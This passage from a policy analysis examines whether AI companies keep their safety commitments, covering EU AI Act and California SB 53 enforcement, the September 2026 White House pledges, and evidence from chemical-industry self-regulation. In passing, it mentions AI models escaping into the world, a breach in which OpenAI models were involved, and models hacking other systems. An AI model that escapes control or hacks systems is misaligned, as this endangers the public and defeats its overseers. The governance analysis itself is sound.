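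This argument has two weaknesses. The Act's wording on a provider's own use applies to AI systems, but Article 55 covers general-purpose models, which come under the Act when a company places them on the market. The use must also be in the EU, and a company could keep its internal model in California.

The Commission may have its strongest case over models that companies have already released. Pistillo distinguishes internal deployment from the duties that a provider of a covered model has before its public release. The Code of Practice asks providers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development. If GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the OpenAI incident, was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for unreleased models would not clearly cover OpenAI's handling of it. The Commission would have a harder case over the second model, which OpenAI had not released.

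OpenAI could also object on timing, because it disclosed the breach in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission might have to show that a failure to manage the risk continued after 2 August.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each incident separately is "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent starts operating in the real world.

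The dispute matters for the Seoul promise to pause, which covers development as well as release. If Scannell is right, the EU could not penalise a company for breaking the part about development, at least for a model the company never released. California requires companies to follow frameworks that explicitly cover internal use, but its maximum penalty is far smaller.

### California's silence on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

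In February 2026, The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex gave California an early chance to enforce SB 53. Ten months later, there was no public lawsuit, settlement or finding that OpenAI had complied.

The silence could mean that Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the complaint, never examined it, or began an investigation without announcing it. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. This suggests that his office did not have enough technical staff for such cases shortly before SB 53 took effect. The office would also have to argue about the meaning of a table and an appendix in OpenAI's framework to win a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

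Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under an older law, California's computer crime statute, over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, Bot Mutiny reports.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. If American companies became more careful that autumn, SB 53 was only one of several possible legal reasons.

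### Plans to strengthen SB 53

On 22 August OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had disclosed the Hugging Face breach the month before. It may have sincerely wanted stricter rules, but a stricter law would also bind its competitors, so supporting one puts OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than tightening its own framework alone.

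Governor Newsom went much further on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that would:

- have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
- make companies develop verified ways of shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
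- let the state cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

The first recommendation would reverse SB 53's approach by letting the state set a minimum standard that Heron's developer would have to meet regardless of its own framework.

None of these recommendations is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide what happens to them. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. These laws should help California build up a supply of auditors, and the November plan would require companies to use them.

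California also has basic questions to settle as it begins to implement its existing law, SB 53. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and other contributors lists several, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters for complaints like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on a vague sentence.

### The threat of federal preemption

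Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If companies expected Congress to preempt SB 53, they would have less reason to worry about breaking it.

Federal action posed a serious threat to state AI laws in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

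Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September 2026 and that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete. SB 53 remained in force, and in November Newsom was proposing to extend it.

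Preemption probably did little to weaken SB 53's financial threat, because that threat was already so small. In the earlier example, Heron's developer faced an expected cost of $75,000 for one violation of a precise framework. Suppose it also believed there was a 40% chance that a court or Congress would void SB 53 before the case ended:

$75,000 × (1 − 0.40) = $45,000

Neither figure would deter a company that stood to gain $50 million from an early release. Preemption matters more for Newsom's plan, because a company has much more to lose from a shutdown order than from a $1 million penalty. The prospect of preemption could also make California reluctant to spend money enforcing a law that might not last.

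At least one company, Anthropic, prepared for SB 53 despite the executive order. It published its compliance framework for the law eight days after Trump signed the order.

### The White House pledges of September 2026

While California was considering stricter rules, the federal government went back to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House.

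According to Duball's summary, the companies will adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They will give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They will also bring in independent auditors, and an independent board committee will review progress reports on the controls.

The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start".

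The promise about oversight staff addresses a problem that may have contributed to the Hugging Face breach. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives pushed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks.

On 3 December, the White House said that all six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

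These dates make the pledges easier to check than those of 2023, which set no deadlines. Of the six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored well on the first White House pledges, Meta and Nvidia scored lower, and xAI never signed them. If early records predict later conduct, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should announce credible auditors on time, and any delays should mostly come from the other three. Six companies are too few to settle the question, but anyone can record this prediction before the deadline.

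A company may hire an auditor for legal reasons, so hiring one would not clearly show that it was keeping a voluntary promise. New York's law takes effect the day after the first deadline, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California may follow. Two signatories also expect a formal EU investigation and would benefit from showing improved controls.

A company can also meet the deadline without accepting much scrutiny. Heron's developer could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December and withhold its testing records until the summer. To judge whether the companies have kept this pledge, outsiders will need to know who the auditors are, what records they can see and whether they can publish their findings.

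## Whether a company's earlier record predicted its later conduct

The companies that scored best on their White House pledges still ranked highest in mid-2026, but by then they had also weakened some of their most important promises. Anthropic, for example, ranked near the top but had abandoned its promise to pause. This section therefore covers both whether companies with better early records later behaved better than their rivals and whether each company did what its own documents said.

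*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* leaves open whether companies put their commitments into practice, because published documents alone cannot show this. It adds that a company that promises less may have stronger internal processes.

### Four companies in two rankings

Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear in both Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments and the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The study used evidence up to the end of 2024, and the index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the EU could fine anyone.

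| Company | White House score | Rank | Index score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 1 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2 | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 76.7% | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 4 | 1.32 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n companies, and d as the difference between a company's two ranks:

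Correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

= 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8

With only four companies, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance 17% of the time. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders. One of these matches the first ranking exactly, and three others swap a single pair of neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

The order of the top three could also easily have been different. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points in the White House study, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, and the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. Moving one point from OpenAI to Anthropic would raise the correlation to 1, while moving one from Anthropic to Google instead would lower it to 0.4. Meta's last place is more secure, since it trails Google by three points in the first ranking and by more than half a grade in the second. But a company that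 is last of four in one ranking would also be last in the other a quarter of the time by chance.

Both scores also reward disclosure. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves. The institute also used press reports, outside tests and a survey, but it relied mainly on public information. It acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. A company with a large policy team could do well in both rankings without being any safer. One of the index's indicators is whether a company kept the Seoul commitments, so the index includes some of the early record.

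The index's "Current Harms" area depends less on what companies say, because it draws heavily on how models perform in safety tests and how well their safeguards resist attack. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D-. These grades still correlate with the White House ranking, but more weakly, at 0.63. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high a quarter of the time.

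The other five companies in the index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI) never signed the White House pledges, and all five scored below Meta. If signing had no connection with the later scores, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of the four signatories taking the top four places. This result is much stronger statistically, but it may be weak evidence about pledges. Four of the five non-signatories are Chinese or French, and the White House recruited mostly American companies, so signing partly reflects a company's size and nationality.

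Whether a company kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was less predictive. xAI published one late and scored 0.65 in the index, while Z.ai, which signed under the name Zhipu AI and still has no framework, scored 0.88.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places in both the winter 2025 edition, before SB 53 took effect, and the summer 2026 edition. Lower down, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A company's early record therefore seems to predict whether it will be among the leaders better than it predicts the order of the rest.

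### Whether companies did what they had promised

The table divides the record at 1 January 2026, when California became the first authority able to penalise a breach.

| Promise | The pledge | Record before 2026 | Record in 2026 | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To publish | A safety framework by February 2025, and a report on each major new model | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories published a framework; reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came weeks late | Still 12 frameworks; OpenAI and Google published reports with their main February releases | Firm on dates, but from few releases |
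| To test | Look for dangerous capabilities before release | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every risk the White House named | Outsiders tested GPT-5.3-Codex; Google did not show when it had tested the Deep Think update | Weak, because companies control most of it |
| To install safeguards | Add protections when a model becomes dangerous | Anthropic and OpenAI activated biology safeguards as a precaution | OpenAI added protections against cyber misuse, but ran the tests behind the July breach without its usual safeguards | Moderate for public products, weak for internal use |
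| To pause | Stop if safeguards cannot make the risk acceptable | xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit; OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened their rules | Anthropic and Meta loosened their rules; OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra | Firm on the texts, weak on conduct |
| To account for changes | Announce revisions and explain them | Companies failed to announce clearly 60% of material changes | The share was 67% | Moderate, since different companies revised in each period |

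Companies were better at keeping their promise to publish model reports in 2026, at least on timing. They did not improve at publishing frameworks, and Zhu still found only twelve developers with one that year. The laws put little pressure on the other eight Seoul signatories to publish one, because SB 53 requires a public framework only from the largest developers and the EU Code lets its signatories send the full text only to the AI Office.

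The evidence on testing is not enough to tell whether a company's earlier record predicted its later conduct. Even when outsiders took part, system cards often mention them only in general terms and give little detail about their methods, according to Brundage and colleagues. So a reader may learn that a company commissioned a test, but not what the test could have detected.

Companies kept their promises about safeguards better when a safeguard let them release a product than they did inside the company, as in OpenAI's July tests.

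At Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promised to pause regardless of what their rivals did, but all four later changed or dropped that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these statements apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

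Anthropic's compliance framework follows the form of the rule on accounting for changes but leaves readers little to check. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu reports that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't compare the versions.

A company's record on a specific promise up to the end of 2025 was at best a rough guide to what it did next. xAI had never explained a revision of its framework, and it did not explain the next one. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, but its report on Gemini 3.1 Pro came out with the model. Anthropic departed furthest from its record, because it had the fullest set of promises and then dropped the most demanding one. A company's overall reputation was a poor guide to whether it would keep a demanding promise.

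### Rival explanations for the changes

Even where conduct changed in 2026, the law may not have been the cause.

The models also changed. A more capable model reaches more thresholds, so its developer has more to report, as with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex. A fair comparison would use models with the same risk rating, but companies rarely release one such model before a legal deadline and another after it.

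Competition probably pushed the other way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of AI governance, argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow, because a company that spends less on safety can undercut its rivals. If SB 53 made companies more open and competition made them less open by the same amount, their record would look unchanged. The paper also notes that a January 2025 executive order revoked federal AI safety requirements, so one source of pressure on American companies weakened just before the EU's duties began.

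The effects of public incidents and of the law are hardest to separate in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, the EU gained its power to fine on 2 August, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on Astra on 7 August. These dates are too close together to show whether the breach or the power to fine mattered more. But OpenAI stopped one kind of training in response to the breach and tested Astra on a scenario based on it, so the breach had some influence, whether or not the power to fine did too.

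Companies also faced a government power unrelated to SB 53 or the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in June 2026, and that within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, citing national security. A company that has had a product suspended this way has more to fear from a second order than from a $1 million penalty in California.

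Listing on a stock market can also make a company more careful. It must then describe its risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them, so its lawyers have reason to check every safety claim. A new listing could explain changes in conduct at a company that first sold shares to the public during the period, but not at Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, which were already listed in 2023.

Early preparation can also hide an effect of the law. Suppose the reports from Heron's developer contained 20 of the 40 details on an auditor's checklist in 2024. The company then hired lawyers to prepare for SB 53, and its reports contained 29 in late 2025 and 30 in 2026. Comparing the reports from just before and after 1 January 2026 would show an increase of only one detail, although the law may have caused all ten added since 2024. The Future of Life Institute observed something similar in the frameworks,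 as five leading companies published or updated fuller versions while the American and European deadlines approached.

### A design that could isolate the law's effect

The standard way to deal with several of these explanations is to compare companies that a law covers with similar ones that it does not, before and after the law takes effect:

Estimated effect = change among covered companies − change among uncovered companies

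Suppose better models would have led every company to add four details to its reports anyway, and the law leads covered companies to add six more. Covered companies then add ten details and uncovered ones add four. Subtracting four from ten gives six, the law's true effect, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison of covered companies would give ten. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the groups moved together in earlier years.

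The EU's and California's laws have different start dates and computing thresholds, which could help separate their effects. Some models are above the EU's threshold but below California's. If reports on these models and on models above both thresholds improved in August 2025, when the EU's duties began, but only reports on the second group improved again in January 2026, when California's law took effect, that law would be a likely cause of the second improvement. Older models could be another comparison group, because the EU's duties don't apply to them until August 2027.

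Researchers would need to choose the checklist before reading any reports and score the reports with names and dates removed, so that their expectations could not affect the scores. They would also need to start the comparison well before each deadline to capture early preparation.

The first weakness of this design is that it compares so few companies. With three covered and three uncovered companies, there are 20 ways to choose which three count as covered. Even if every covered company improved more than every uncovered one, chance would produce that result one time in 20. If one uncovered company improved more than the least improved covered one, the figure would rise to two in 20, which most researchers would not accept as evidence. The groups may be even smaller, because the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations in May came from only two companies, xAI and OpenAI.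 Counting each model separately would not help much, because one team at each company probably writes all its reports.

The other weakness is that this design detects less of a law's effect the more the law also improves reports it doesn't cover. When Heron's developer writes a better template to satisfy California, it will probably use the same template for its smaller models and for customers in Japan. Suppose the uncovered reports gain four of the six details this way, on top of the four they would have gained anyway. The estimate becomes 10 − 8 = 2, although the law's true effect on covered reports is still six.

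### Voluntary programmes in the chemical industry

Older industries have many more firms than frontier AI, and governments have measured some of their conduct for decades. The closest parallel to the AI pledges is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after several disasters, above all the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. By the time of the study below, the association had never expelled a member for not meeting the requirements.

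King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that American plants must file by law. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that two pounds of arsenic counted as much as 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry that year.

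Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. In the main analysis, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this method depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence from either method that it helped.

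The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years, so comparing members only with their own earlier records would have made Responsible Care look effective. Most evidence on the AI pledges has the same weakness, because nearly every leading American developer signed at least one set of them, leaving few comparable companies that signed none.

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Because firms chose whether to join, they used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected membership but, they assumed, not accidents. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated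 a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

One possible reason for the different results is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies would be more likely to keep promises to protect their model weights, which are very valuable to them, than promises to prevent harm to other people. There is too little public information about the security of weights to test this.

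The programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005, which is relevant to the plan to bring auditors into AI companies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Both results count against assuming that an auditor's visit changes conduct by itself, though neither proves that certification did nothing.

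King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose safety body twice gave the government regulator its assessments of members. The regulator ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". An AI auditor would resemble Responsible Care's certifiers if it reported only to the company, but would be closer to the nuclear model if its findings reached the AI Office or an attorney general.

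A voluntary programme can also benefit its members without changing what they do. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the chemical industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one firm did less damage to the others. AI companies might value joint pledges for the same reason, since a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them.

The parallel with AI is closest in how the promises work, since companies in both industries set most of their own targets and judged their own progress. It is weaker on measurement, because chemical plants emit something every day and the law required them to report it, whereas AI companies promised to prevent disasters that may be very rare and have no measure comparable to pounds of arsenic released.

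### Pledges under the US Clean Air Act

The American Clean Air Act offers evidence on what happens when companies make voluntary promises while a regulator is already watching them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities subject to the Act between 1993 and 2003 that had committed to regulate themselves. They asked when such a commitment led to better compliance and found three patterns:

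- Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- They were also more likely to do so when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.
- Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

The first two findings are compatible because surveillance is different from threats. A regulator can frequently inspect every plant in a district without threatening to fine any that refuse to make a promise. Short and Toffel argue that a company that commits under threat has less motivation of its own to keep its promise.

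If this applies to AI, the promises of 2023 and 2024 had an advantage because companies made them without an explicit threat of penalties, but a serious handicap because nobody inspected the companies afterwards. How often anyone checks may then matter more than when fines became possible, and the AI Office had about two people per model when its powers began. The White House pledges of September 2026 would also start from a weaker position at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the EU was already questioning both companies about their security breaches.

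Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* examined facilities that had committed to find and disclose their own violations. On average, these facilities then had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. The study found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records, but not among those with more problematic histories.

Both studies suggest that a company's early record can predict whether it keeps a voluntary promise, and they are the closest that evidence from outside AI comes to a direct answer. However, those records came from years of compliance with a law that regulators were enforcing, and AI companies have no comparable history. Their White House scores measure what they chose to publish, so a high score is not the same as a clean record. The AI Office and California could build compliance records over the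 next few years, but only if they inspect companies that have not reported problems themselves.
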